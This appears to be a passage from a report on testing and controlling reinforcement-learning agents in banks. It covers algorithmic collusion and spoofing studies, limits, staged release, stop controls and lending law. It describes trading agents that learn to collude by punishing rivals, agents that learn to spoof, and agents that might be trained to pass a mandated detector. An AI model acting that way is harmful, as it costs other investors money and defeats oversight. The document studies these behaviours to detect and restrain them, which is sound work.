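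A Q-learning agent can learn such a policy if its state includes the other bank's last rate. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea of algorithmic collusion to about 2015 and credits Calvano and colleagues' 2020 study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, with making it widely discussed. In that study, Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market. The researchers documented collusion by forcing one agent to deviate and observing how its rivals retaliated, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes.

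Removing the rival's price from an agent's state does not guarantee competition. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work in which bandit algorithms also reached prices above the competitive level, even though they cannot plan to punish a rival.

### Trading agents that learn to hold back

Traders have more trouble monitoring each other than shops do, because they usually see only a market price that many people influence. The working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether collusion could survive under these conditions.

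In each period of the simulation, two informed traders learn exactly what a short-lived asset will pay, and each chooses how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders. A third group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is below its usual level. A market maker sees only the combined order of the informed and noise traders, and sets the price to balance the cost of holding the asset against the pricing error.

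The more the informed traders buy, the more they raise the price they pay. Suppose there are two of them, the asset is worth 2, its usual value is 1, and each unit they buy raises the price by 0.002, roughly as in the main simulation. If they compete, each buys about 167 units, the price rises to 1.67 and each earns about 56. If they acted as a cartel, each would buy 125 units, the price would rise only to 1.50 and each would earn 62.5. But if one kept to 125 units, the other could buy 187.5 and earn about 70, leaving the first with 47. Each trader therefore has an incentive to abandon the cartel, as each of the two lenders does.

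Dou and colleagues replaced both informed traders with Q-learning agents that observe the last price, the last asset value and the current value. Each chooses from 15 order sizes, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.01. Random exploration gradually fades to almost nothing. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, and stopped only when the agents' policies had not changed for a million periods in a row. They measured collusion as:

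collusion = (agents' profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. With little noise trading and many investors who ignore news, the average score was about 0.75. Profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because a perfect cartel of two earns 12.5% more in this market.

In that setting, the agents learned to punish. The researchers pushed the price with unexpected orders of different sizes. An order worth 0.25% of an agent's usual trade did not change what the agents did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led both agents to trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more, both agents responded aggressively and both lost money. When they removed the last price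 from what the agents could observe, the excess profit fell to zero.

The agents learned to punish deviations without needing to understand punishment. Early in training, large orders are profitable because the other agent often trades at random. Once both agents regularly place large orders, profits shrink and the estimated values of those orders fall. Through occasional exploration, the agents then find that small orders earn more after a small price move, and both settle on them. After a large move, large orders remain the better choice, so any deviation that moves the price that much triggers them.

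With heavy noise trading, the price contains too little information about the other agent's orders for this to work. When one agent was forced to deviate, the other did not respond. The agents still earned more than competitive profits because they misjudged large orders. Suppose a large order is worth 10 on average and a small one 8. If random trading causes a heavy loss and the estimate for the large order falls to 5, the agent switches to the small order and rarely places the large orders that would correct the estimate. If luck instead raises the estimate to 15, the agent keeps placing large orders until the estimate comes back down. Noise affects large orders more, so agents wrongly abandon them more often than small ones.

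This biased learning also appeared when few investors ignored news, because the market maker then kept the price closer to the asset's value and informed traders had to be more cautious. In both cases, the extra profit came from other market participants. With little noise, each agent earned about 54 per period, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. With heavy noise, each agent earned about the same, but those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Greater collusion also made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate.

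In later work that Goldstein (2026) presented at a European Central Bank forum, more sophisticated agents learned to push prices up together and then sell, causing a bubble and a crash. Central banks have reasons beyond manipulation and collusion to worry about that result.

### Market makers, execution and loan pricing

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), a market-making agent trained in a zero-sum contest won orders from its rival and narrowed the average gap between buying and selling prices. This result depends heavily on the reward. In a zero-sum contest, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so the two can't gain from colluding. A bank's agent is normally rewarded for its own profit, so it can benefit when a rival also keeps the gap wide.

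Researchers are now testing whether execution agents punish one another as well. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) argues for experiments that force one agent to deviate and record how the others respond. It cites a study of electricity markets in which punitive bids followed a deviation and then faded, but only in some market configurations. High profits alone would not have distinguished those configurations from the others.

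There seems to be little or no comparable work on loan pricing. Khraishi and Okhrati's pricing agent observed competitors' rates, but those rates came from old records and could not respond to its quotes. Their study therefore provides no evidence about what would happen if several lenders used such agents.

### Objections to the collusion experiments

Agents in the trading experiments trained for about 20 million to 50 billion periods. At one decision a second on a stock exchange, that would take more than three years at the low end and over 8,000 at the high end. Dou and colleagues answer the objection that this is too slow for real markets by saying that firms train agents in simulated markets before using them. Faster learning would weaken the objection more for trading than for lending. If agents needed only 50,000 periods, training would take about two days for a trading agent making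 one decision a second, but more than 900 years for a lender that changes its rates weekly. Lenders' agents would therefore be more likely to learn collusion in a simulator than from each other in the real market.

Two banks' agents would train separately in simulation and meet only after release, so an agent that has learned to cooperate with copies of itself may lose money to a different one. Dou and colleagues used the same algorithm and settings for all the traders in their main experiments. They say this similarity helps collusion but isn't necessary for it, and that it could arise in practice if firms build on the same underlying models. They also ran simulations in which the agents had different learning rates.

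They also suggest that no trader would want a better algorithm, because rivals would copy it and everyone's profits would fall. This is unconvincing because each firm would still gain by adopting one first, just as each lender in the earlier example gains by undercutting the other.

Another objection is that simple Q-learning exaggerates the problem. The evidence suggests the opposite for collusion through learned punishment, which grew stronger when agents had more information about past trading. The objection is more persuasive for collusion through biased learning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites research showing that too little exploration can produce results that only look collusive. *Learning to Charge More* describes agents that priced competitively when they also updated the values of actions they had not taken, using the profits those actions would have earned. A bank that trains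 in a simulator can calculate those profits, but they will be only as accurate as the simulator.

The results held across a range of learning rates and exploration schedules, but the amount of collusion depended on the market. With little noise trading, collusion fell as the number of informed traders rose from four to nine. Most studies of algorithmic collusion look at markets with only two firms, so they probably overstate the danger in markets with many competitors.

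Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how it can exist without an agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results: profits above the competitive level, and a chance for each trader to gain briefly by deviating at the others' expense. Under that definition, biased learning counts as collusion even though no trader punishes another for deviating. Investors get the same worse prices whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

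There appears to be no publicly documented case of a bank's trained agents colluding with a rival's. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but this was a general remark. Goldstein says limited data makes real markets hard to study. Outside banking, *Learning to Charge More* cites a study in which pricing software raised margins only at fuel stations with local competition. The result is consistent with collusion, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused it.

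### Intent and agreement in the law

American law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Byrd notes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, has said that reckless trading is not spoofing. An agent that learned to spoof by accident might therefore not break this rule. But a bank that found the behaviour in testing and released the agent anyway would have much more trouble arguing that the spoofing was accidental. Laws elsewhere may give more weight to the effect on the market.

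Collusion poses a similar difficulty. American antitrust law applies to financial markets and generally requires an agreement. Investigators look for one in communications or other evidence of shared intent, but agents that settle on high prices independently leave no such evidence. According to *Learning to Charge More*, the algorithmic pricing cases brought in American courts so far have all fitted the requirement for an agreement. Banks that buy the same pricing agent from one supplier may be in a weaker legal position, because a court could treat the supplier as the hub of a conspiracy.

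Byrd proposes that regulators recommend or require a set of detectors for disruptive behaviour, and so judge a firm by its precautions instead of the agent's intent. For pricing, *Learning to Charge More* describes a proposed statistical audit that regulators could run on the data an algorithm collects to check whether its prices are plausibly non-collusive. Both proposals would give banks a duty they could meet before harm occurs. But a mandatory detector could also encourage firms to train agents until they pass it, and Byrd's results suggest that other traders can suffer large losses even when an agent's score is low.

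### A test procedure

The bank should test a frozen copy of the agent in a simulator where other traders respond to its orders, because a replay of past data can't show whether those orders would deceive other traders or make them retaliate. The bank should also keep a complete record of orders, changes, cancellations and trades.

Most cancelled orders are legitimate, because traders must update their prices when the market moves. To detect spoofing, the reviewer should look for large orders on one side of the market that the agent cancels soon after trading on the other side. The reviewer can then have the simulator fill some of those orders unexpectedly. If the agent placed them in order to trade, the fills should not normally cause heavy losses. If they regularly do, the agent's profit probably depends on the orders going unfilled. Byrd suspects that unexpected fills explain the spoofing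 agent's rare but very large losses.

The bank can also retrain the agent without the ability to leave orders in the book or cancel them. In Byrd's market, this reduced the daily profit from $61,764 to $405. A large drop shows that the profit depends on those abilities, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because patient orders are also a legitimate way to save money. The reviewer can also check the results of other traders. If the agent's gains come mainly from traders who rely on the order book, a low detector score isn't enough to rule out manipulation.

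To test for collusion, the bank should run the agent against copies of itself, separately trained versions, different algorithms and simple fixed rules. It can then measure where the agents' profits fall between the competitive level and the cartel level. The bank has to calculate both levels for the simulator, because a profitable agent may just be skilful.

The bank should then force one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period, or to cut its loan rate, and compare the result with an otherwise identical run. In a separate test, it should shift the market price by several different amounts, because a punishment policy typically ignores small changes, responds strongly above some threshold and later returns to normal. Removing rivals' prices from the state and retraining can confirm what the agent was using to monitor its rivals.

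Testing a single training run is not enough. If learned punishment appears in a third of runs, there is about a 13% chance that it appears in none of five runs, and about a 2% chance that it appears in none of ten. The bank should also test the exact version it plans to release, because the other runs show only what the training process tends to produce.

These tests will miss biased learning, which involves no punishment. *Learning to Charge More* makes the same point about what it calls naive collusion. To detect biased learning, the bank can replace one agent with a new one, freeze the others, and train the new agent against them with much more exploration. If the new agent earns more than the original by trading aggressively or charging less, the original was not using its most profitable strategy, and its caution may be keeping everyone's profits high.

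An agent that passes could still collude with a rival's agent that the bank has never seen, or learn to do so if training continues after release. It could also manipulate the market in a way that the detector and the reviewer both miss. Testing against competitors' agents would be more informative, but banks that arranged this among themselves could end up communicating in the way that antitrust investigators look for. A regulator would be better placed to collect the agents and run them together.

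## Setting limits, releasing in stages and stopping the agent

Tests can miss a harmful policy, so a bank also needs controls that still work when they do. The strongest controls are hard limits outside the policy, such as a list of forbidden actions or a cap on order size. These hold whatever the agent has learned, if the bank has coded them correctly and every action passes through them. A limit on results, such as the most a portfolio may lose, also depends on a forecast of those results. Limits that apply only during training hold only on average or with some probability. A penalty in the reward guarantees nothing by itself, as the earlier example of a $50 penalty showed.

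### Blocking and capping actions

An action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If a neural network gives each action a score, the software sets the scores of forbidden actions to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. The New York tax system that Abe and colleagues describe also ruled out illegal actions in advance. With projection, the agent can choose any action, and separate software replaces a forbidden one with the nearest permitted one. If the agent chooses to buy 80,000 shares and the cap is 50,000, the bank buys 50,000.

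A mask has to apply to the training calculation as well as to the agent's choices. Suppose a second credit limit increase next quarter would be worth €30 but is forbidden, and the best permitted action is worth €12. If the "max" term in Q-learning still includes the forbidden increase, a discount factor of 0.9 means the target for today's decision is inflated by 0.9 × (€30 − €12) = €16.20, which the bank can never earn. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) reports that trading simulators use masks inconsistently and often leave them out of this calculation.

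Projection can hide a bad policy. An agent trained behind a cap of 50,000 shares isn't penalized for requesting 5 million, because it gets 50,000 either way. If the bank later raises the cap to 200,000, the agent's orders could quadruple. *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection* (2026), a study of battery storage, notes that executing only permitted actions doesn't show that the policy requested only permitted actions. When the study combined a mask with projection, the projection never had to change anything. A bank can use the same combination and treat any correction by the projection as a sign of a fault in the mask. It should also record what the agent requested as well as what it did.

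An agent that may raise a customer's credit limit by 10% every quarter can more than double it in two years. The bank therefore needs to cap totals as well as single actions, with limits for each customer or stock, for everything the agent does in a day, and for the bank's overall exposure. For a trading agent, these limits should count open orders as well as positions the bank already holds.

The software also needs a default for states in which no action is permitted. It can leave a credit limit unchanged, but doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice in hedging, so the bank has to prepare a simple substitute.

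### Limits that depend on a forecast

A bank can cap the size of an order exactly, but not the size of a loss, which depends on future prices. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from its highest point so far. Before each trade, the software predicts the portfolio's next value by cautiously assuming that each share will return its recent average minus a chosen number of standard deviations. If the average is zero, the standard deviation is 1% and the chosen number is two, the software assumes a fall of 2%. If the share opens 6% lower the next morning, the portfolio may breach its limit even though every trade passed the check.

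Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, uses a rule that slows the agent down as it approaches a limit:

next headroom ≥ (1 − α) × present headroom

Headroom is the distance to the limit, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of it that the agent may use in one step. Suppose a trading desk may hold positions worth up to 10 times its capital and now holds 8 times, so its headroom is 2. If α = 0.25, at least 1.5 must remain after the next step, so the desk's positions can be worth at most 8.5 times its capital. A solver finds the permitted trade closest to the one the agent requested and records which rule forced the change.

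Zhang's guarantee holds only when some trade satisfies all the rules and the model's errors stay within an assumed margin. If no trade satisfies all the rules, the software applies a penalty and logs the event. This is most likely to happen when several limits bind at once, as they might in a crash. Zhang reports that such cases were rare, but tested the system only in simulated markets.

### Constrained training and its average

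A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent two totals to track. Each step produces a reward and also a cost, such as money lost or customers in arrears. The aim is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit. Training software commonly combines the two in an expression called the Lagrangian:

objective = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − limit)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The agent changes its policy to raise the objective, while the software adjusts λ. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and cooling in buildings, uses this update:

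new λ = λ + η × (average cost in the latest round − limit)

η sets how fast λ adjusts, and λ cannot fall below zero. Suppose the limit is an average loss of €1 million a month, λ is 2 and η is 0.5. If the latest policy's average loss is €1.4 million, λ rises to 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.2, and losses count for more in the next round. If the average loss is €0.8 million, λ falls to 1.9.

With a fixed λ, the method is an ordinary penalty on each step, as *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for a spacecraft. If training adjusts λ to meet a limit, the bank can set that limit in euros instead of guessing the size of the penalty. But λ still controls only the average loss. A policy that loses €100 million in 1% of months and nothing otherwise loses an average of €1 million a month, so it meets a €1 million limit.

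Limiting the probability of a large loss might not rule out that policy either. If the bank allows losses above €10 million in up to 2% of months, the policy passes, and it would still pass if the rare loss were €1 billion. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes as common in portfolio management, accounts for the size of the loss. The worst 5% of months consist of the 1% with a €100 million loss and 4% with none, so the CVaR, which is the average loss over those months, is €20 million.

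It is hard to estimate. Ten years of monthly records have about a 30% chance of containing no €100 million loss. A simulator can produce many more months, but its rare disasters are the part whose realism the bank has the least evidence to judge.

Even with plenty of simulated data, training often produces agents that fail to meet a strict limit. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) required that total cost exceed a set amount in at most 2% of attempts. They trained each method 30 times on two simulated robot tasks and a small grid game. One method that limits CVaR met the requirement in 0%, 87% and 53% of runs on the three tasks, while their own method met it in 100%, 87% and 87%.

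It did so by being very cautious. For a 2% limit, it aims to keep the average cost seven standard deviations below the maximum, whereas about two would be enough if costs followed a normal curve. On the first task it earned a reward of 81, compared with 123 for the CVaR method and 1,321 for an agent with no limit. There was reason for the caution, since a normal curve would have understated the rate of violations on that task by a factor of about two million. Large trading losses are also more common than a normal curve predicts, although the tasks here were not financial.

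The timing of a limit also matters. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) limits the CVaR of an investor's wealth at the end of a period. In its experiments, the limit mainly improved the worst final results, and it seemed to restrain risk earlier in the period too. But a portfolio that falls 40% by June and recovers by December can satisfy a year-end limit, even if the bank would have had to sell in June. Limits checked at every action can take effect in time, but they give little indication of the combined effect of a year of permitted actions. A bank can use both, choosing the policy with a CVaR limit and then checking each action against limits while the policy runs.

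### An agent with an investment mandate

*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) compares several of these controls on the same portfolio problem. A mandate is a client's written rules for a portfolio, such as the largest share it may put in one asset, and in this problem the rules change with market conditions. After training, the researchers removed every safeguard between the policies and the simulated trades and counted the days on which each portfolio broke the mandate.

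| Method | Days in breach |
|---|---|
| Two agents trained without limits | 96.2% and 97.9% |
| Agent with a penalty in the reward | 33.4% |
| Agent with constrained training | 4.8% |
| Equal amounts of each asset, adjusted to fit the mandate | 0% |

The comparison between the penalised and constrained agents is fair because both had the same observations, training budget and information about violations. Constrained training also reduced annual volatility from about 20% to 12% and the largest fall in value from roughly 30% to 25%, but it lowered the Sharpe ratio by about 0.1.

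Still, 4.8% of days is about 12 trading days a year, which few clients would accept. The constrained agent would need a hard limit as well, although the limit would intervene much less often. The equal-weight rule, which has no learned policy, never broke the mandate, and its Sharpe ratio of 0.80 was higher than that of every constrained agent. A bank with these results would have little reason to use any of the agents.

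### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital's failure in 2012 happened because obsolete code ran by mistake, and Citigroup's in 2022 because a trader typed a number into the wrong box. Neither involved a learning agent, but both are relevant because a bank would put the same kinds of limits and alerts around one.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes a software release at Knight, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, Knight began handling orders for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. In the days before, its staff had copied new code to the servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

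The missed server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a signal that switched it on. The function had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so it now sent orders indefinitely.

In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

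The account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Managers watched the positions grow on a screen that didn't show the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the servers with those entering them.

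Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. While the system was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old function there too. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

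### Citigroup's trading error, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. Because a price feed was down, the software substituted a price of −1, so the field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

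A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. Hard limits on individual orders stopped $248 billion, and the trader approved the remaining $196 billion on a final confirmation screen. The trading system rejected another $7 billion and began selling the rest gradually.

It sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed an unexpected position on another screen and, after several attempts, cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

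The most important missing control was a hard limit on the total value of a basket of orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. The London desk limited each order to $2 billion, but 349 orders of that size could total $698 billion. After the error, Citigroup cut the per-order limit to $250 million and added a basket limit of $4 billion.

Monitoring failed too. The team that usually watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Staff on that desk were calling other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of British banks, says another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader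 had cancelled the order.

The PRA also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed a trade through all of them. The regulators fined it £61.6 million in total. A bank testing the limits on an agent should send a deliberately absurd order through the whole chain of systems, in a test environment, with one price feed switched off.

### When human approval adds anything

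The final confirmation screen at Citigroup correctly showed the order's value as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader still clicked "OK". A person's approval is only useful if they have information the agent lacks, enough time to use it, and real freedom to refuse. A loan officer can phone an applicant and learn that she has just changed jobs, but an officer who sees only the agent's inputs and recommendation has much less to add.

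Human approval also becomes a formality when there are too many decisions to check properly. Suppose an agent recommends 19,000 credit limit increases in a quarter. If a careful check takes ten minutes, the bank needs six or seven full-time reviewers. A single reviewer would have about 90 seconds per customer. An execution agent that acts every second leaves no time to approve each action, so people have to approve the order and the limits beforehand and watch for reasons to stop the agent.

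The bank can make better use of reviewers by sending them fewer cases, such as the largest increases, customers unlike those in the training records, and decisions that differ sharply from the old rule. It can also test reviewers by adding a few recommendations it knows are wrong and having software block them from taking effect. If reviewers approve 18 out of 20 wrong recommendations, the bank should stop counting their approval as a control.

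### Releasing the agent in stages

After shadow running, the bank can release the agent in steps, each with written conditions for moving forward or back. The table gives an example for credit limits, though the right thresholds depend on the bank.

| Stage | Who decides | Move forward if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Staff see each recommendation and decide | The agent makes no forbidden requests for three months, and reviewers can explain most disagreements | Inputs are missing or wrong in more than 1% of cases |
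| Small share | The agent, for 2,000 customers and increases of up to €500 | A full year shows no serious harm, and the bank has practised going back | Late payments exceed a set level, or any action gets past a hard limit |
| Wider use | The agent, for most eligible customers, with a small group left under the old rule | Each expansion passes a fresh review | Results fall below those of the group under the old rule |

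Results from the advice stage can be misleading because staff may follow the agent mainly in easy cases, where customers default less often whether or not the advice is good.

In the second stage, the caps limit the damage without relying on a forecast. The agent can grant at most 2,000 × €500 = €1 million of extra credit, so the bank can lose at most €1 million on that credit, although customers who borrow too much may also stop repaying older debts. As the earlier calculation of trial sizes showed, 2,000 customers are too few to detect a modest rise in defaults. This stage can reveal faults and disasters, but the bank needs a larger trial to learn whether the new policy is better than the old one.

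The bank should name the person who can order a return to the old policy, and make some triggers for that return automatic. It also has to expect false alarms. If a trigger checked monthly has a 1 in 40 chance of going off by luck, it will do so at least once in about a quarter of years. Zhang proposes graded responses for a hedging agent. If the safety software makes an ordinary correction, the bank just logs it. If a limit cannot be met, the bank reduces trade sizes, and if the solver fails, it switches to a simpler system.

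A rollback also requires an earlier version that works. Knight returned to an earlier version when it removed its new code, and this made its losses worse. A staged release tests only what the agent does in each stage. Knight copied its code gradually from server to server, but this couldn't have revealed the fault because the orders that triggered it did not arrive until 1 August.

### Drift and retraining

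A frozen policy can become unsuitable because the world around it changes, which is known as drift. Lenders often measure changes in a model's inputs with the population stability index:

index = sum over groups of (share now − share at approval) × ln(share now / share at approval)

Suppose that at approval, 50% of customers used little of their credit limit, 30% used a moderate amount and 20% used most of it. If the shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%, the population stability index is 0.14. Lenders commonly investigate values above 0.1 and treat 0.25 as a major change.

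The index misses changes in behaviour among customers who look the same. After large job losses, people with the same card usage as before might default twice as often. The agent can also cause drift. Raising a limit from €1,000 to €1,500 for a customer who owes €400 immediately cuts her usage from 40% to 27%. Comparing the agent's customers with the group left under the old rule helps identify the cause. A recession will affect both groups, while a change in only one probably comes from the agent.

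Limits can become outdated too. Citigroup's software suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, the bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error. The FCA found that the old threshold would have stopped more of the orders. A temporary change to a limit should expire automatically unless someone renews it.

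Retraining produces a new policy even if the code and reward stay the same, so the bank should treat that policy as a new model version and repeat the tests and the staged release. Averages can hide large differences between versions, since two versions might each raise limits for 19% of customers but choose mostly different people. The bank should therefore run both on the same customers and examine those whose treatment would change. It should also keep the small random variation recommended earlier, so that each retraining has a range of actions to learn from.

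An agent that updates itself every day goes through about 90 versions a quarter, and the bank has tested only the first. Restricting each update is not enough, because small changes add up. If each daily update could raise the probability of a credit limit increase by one percentage point, that probability could go from 10% to 100% in 90 days. During training, Zhang's method penalises distance from a moving average of recent policies, which discourages sudden jumps, but the average can itself drift a long way. A bank that allows continued learning should measure how far the agent has moved from the approved version and freeze it when that distance becomes too large. For credit limits, where mistakes may take a year to appear, freezing the agent from the start is safer. A bandit that chooses between two approved reminder texts can keep learning with little risk.

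### Switching the agent off

After switching an agent off, the bank still has to deal with the decisions the agent has already made. For an execution agent, the stop procedure should cancel its open orders in the market, confirm the cancellations with the exchange, and pass the unfinished client order to a trader or another algorithm.

A hedging agent is harder to stop because the options remain after it stops trading. Suppose it holds 50,000 shares against options the bank has sold. Selling the shares at once would expose the bank to every rise in the price, while keeping them protects the bank only for a while. If the share price rises and the options start to behave like 80,000 shares, the bank loses €30,000 for each further €1 rise. The bank therefore needs an ordinary hedging method ready to take over, and staff who still know how to run it.

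Loans and credit limits can outlast the agent by years. If it raised 10,000 limits by €500 each, customers can still draw €5 million after the bank switches it off. Cutting the unused credit would reduce that exposure, but it could harm people who have done nothing wrong and push some into arrears. The bank should at least store the agent's version with every decision so it can find the affected accounts. In collections, it also has to pass on existing payment plans and promises to whoever takes over, or a customer who has agreed to pay on Friday may get a demand on Monday.

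The stop control, which supervisors also expect of trading firms, should run on separate software so that a fault in the agent's system cannot disable it. The person on duty should be able to use it without asking the business that profits from the agent. Banks should practise using it, because delay can be expensive. Knight's eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute its system kept trading.

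## Meeting legal duties to borrowers

When a bank refuses credit, it often has a legal duty to explain why. Banks must also avoid unlawful discrimination and check that borrowers can afford to repay. Most of these rules are designed for a single decision about an application. An agent that reviews a card limit every quarter, or chooses the next step in collecting an overdue debt every week, makes a long series of smaller decisions, and the rules cover only some of them.

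### Which decisions the rules cover

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and gives refused applicants a right to know the reasons. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules, and Regulation Z requires card issuers to consider a customer's ability to pay. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions made by software alone. A new Consumer Credit Directive governs consumer lending, and the AI Act will add duties for systems that assess creditworthiness. British lenders must follow the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must also follow rules on automated decisions that Parliament rewrote in 2025.

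| Rule | Status | Changes to credit limits | Collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to give reasons | In force | Applies if the customer asked for an increase, or if the bank cuts her limit while she is up to date | Does not cover action on an account in default |
| US ban on discrimination | In force, but narrower since July 2026 | Applies | Applies |
| US ability-to-pay rule for cards | In force | Applies to every increase | Does not apply |
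| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Applies from 20 November 2026 | New assessment before a significant increase | Reasonable forbearance before enforcement |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Applies if the effect on the customer is significant | Same test |
| EU AI Act, creditworthiness duties | Due 2 December 2027 | Probably apply if the agent assesses creditworthiness | Not named in the list of high-risk uses |
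| UK Consumer Duty | In force since 2023 | Applies | Applies |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Rewritten by a 2025 act | Apply if the effect on the customer is significant | Same test |

The new directive covers loans of up to €100,000, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). It takes effect through national laws, which many countries were late in passing. In January 2026 the European Commission gave more than 20 governments two months to report full implementation of the directive and a related law, according to MLex's *EU tells more than 20 countries to apply consumer finance laws* (2026).

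Existing agreements mostly stay under the old rules until they end, with some exceptions for open-ended credit, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026). One agent may therefore manage some cards under the old rules and others under the new ones. The European Union's *Directive 2008/48/EC* (2008) already required lenders to update a customer's financial information when the lender and customer agreed to change the total credit, so a bank would lose little by applying the newer standard to every card.

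### Giving a truthful reason

Under Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. It must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she fell short of its internal standards or a minimum score isn't enough. A customer who asks for a higher limit and is refused has this right to reasons. But if an agent reviews her account unprompted and leaves the limit unchanged, she has no such right and may never know that the review took place.

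Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, gives consumers three rights when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. They can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment (including its logic and risks), give the lender their own view, and have a person review the decision. The lender must tell rejected applicants about these rights.

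In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered what an explanation should contain. The case began when someone was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to a plain account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by showing how far different personal data would have changed the result.

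Rappi's design would make that difficult, because the agent takes customers in turn and observes the running total of extra provisions from its earlier decisions. If two customers have identical records, the one earlier in the queue could get a limit increase while the later one gets none because the total has risen. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues report that offers became more restrictive once provisions reached 14% of the possible total. They shuffled the customers in every training episode to prevent the order from biasing the agent, but a customer's place in the queue can still affect the decision when a lender runs the policy.

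Their paper doesn't discuss what the lender should tell the second customer, so the following is an inference from the design. Giving "insufficient income" or "too many missed payments" as the reason would be false, because the first customer got the increase with the same record. The lender could instead write that it had already committed too much to other customers before it reached her account. It can test this by rerunning the policy for her with the running total set to zero. If she then gets the increase, the lender refused it because of her place in the queue.

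Even that explanation would be misleading, because the study set no cap on provisions and, as noted earlier, the running total doesn't affect any customer's reward. The different treatment may instead reflect incomplete training. Each customer appeared once in each of about 3,000 episodes. The total moved in steps of 1% and ended at 46% in the trained policy, so over that range the agent would have met a given customer about 65 times at each percentage. With an exploration rate of 10%, it would have tried the action it rated lower only about three of those times, though similar customers would have added some experience. The most accurate reason might be that the agent had learned too little about customers like her at that point in the queue.

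If a lender really has a fixed budget for provisions, it can assess everyone first and then give increases to the highest-ranked customers. It can then tell those who miss out which facts put them below the cut-off. The lender could break exact ties by lottery, and would at least be truthful if it openly said so. Sorting the queue by account age or surname would be worse than shuffling it, because it could put recent immigrants or people of one ethnic origin at the back.

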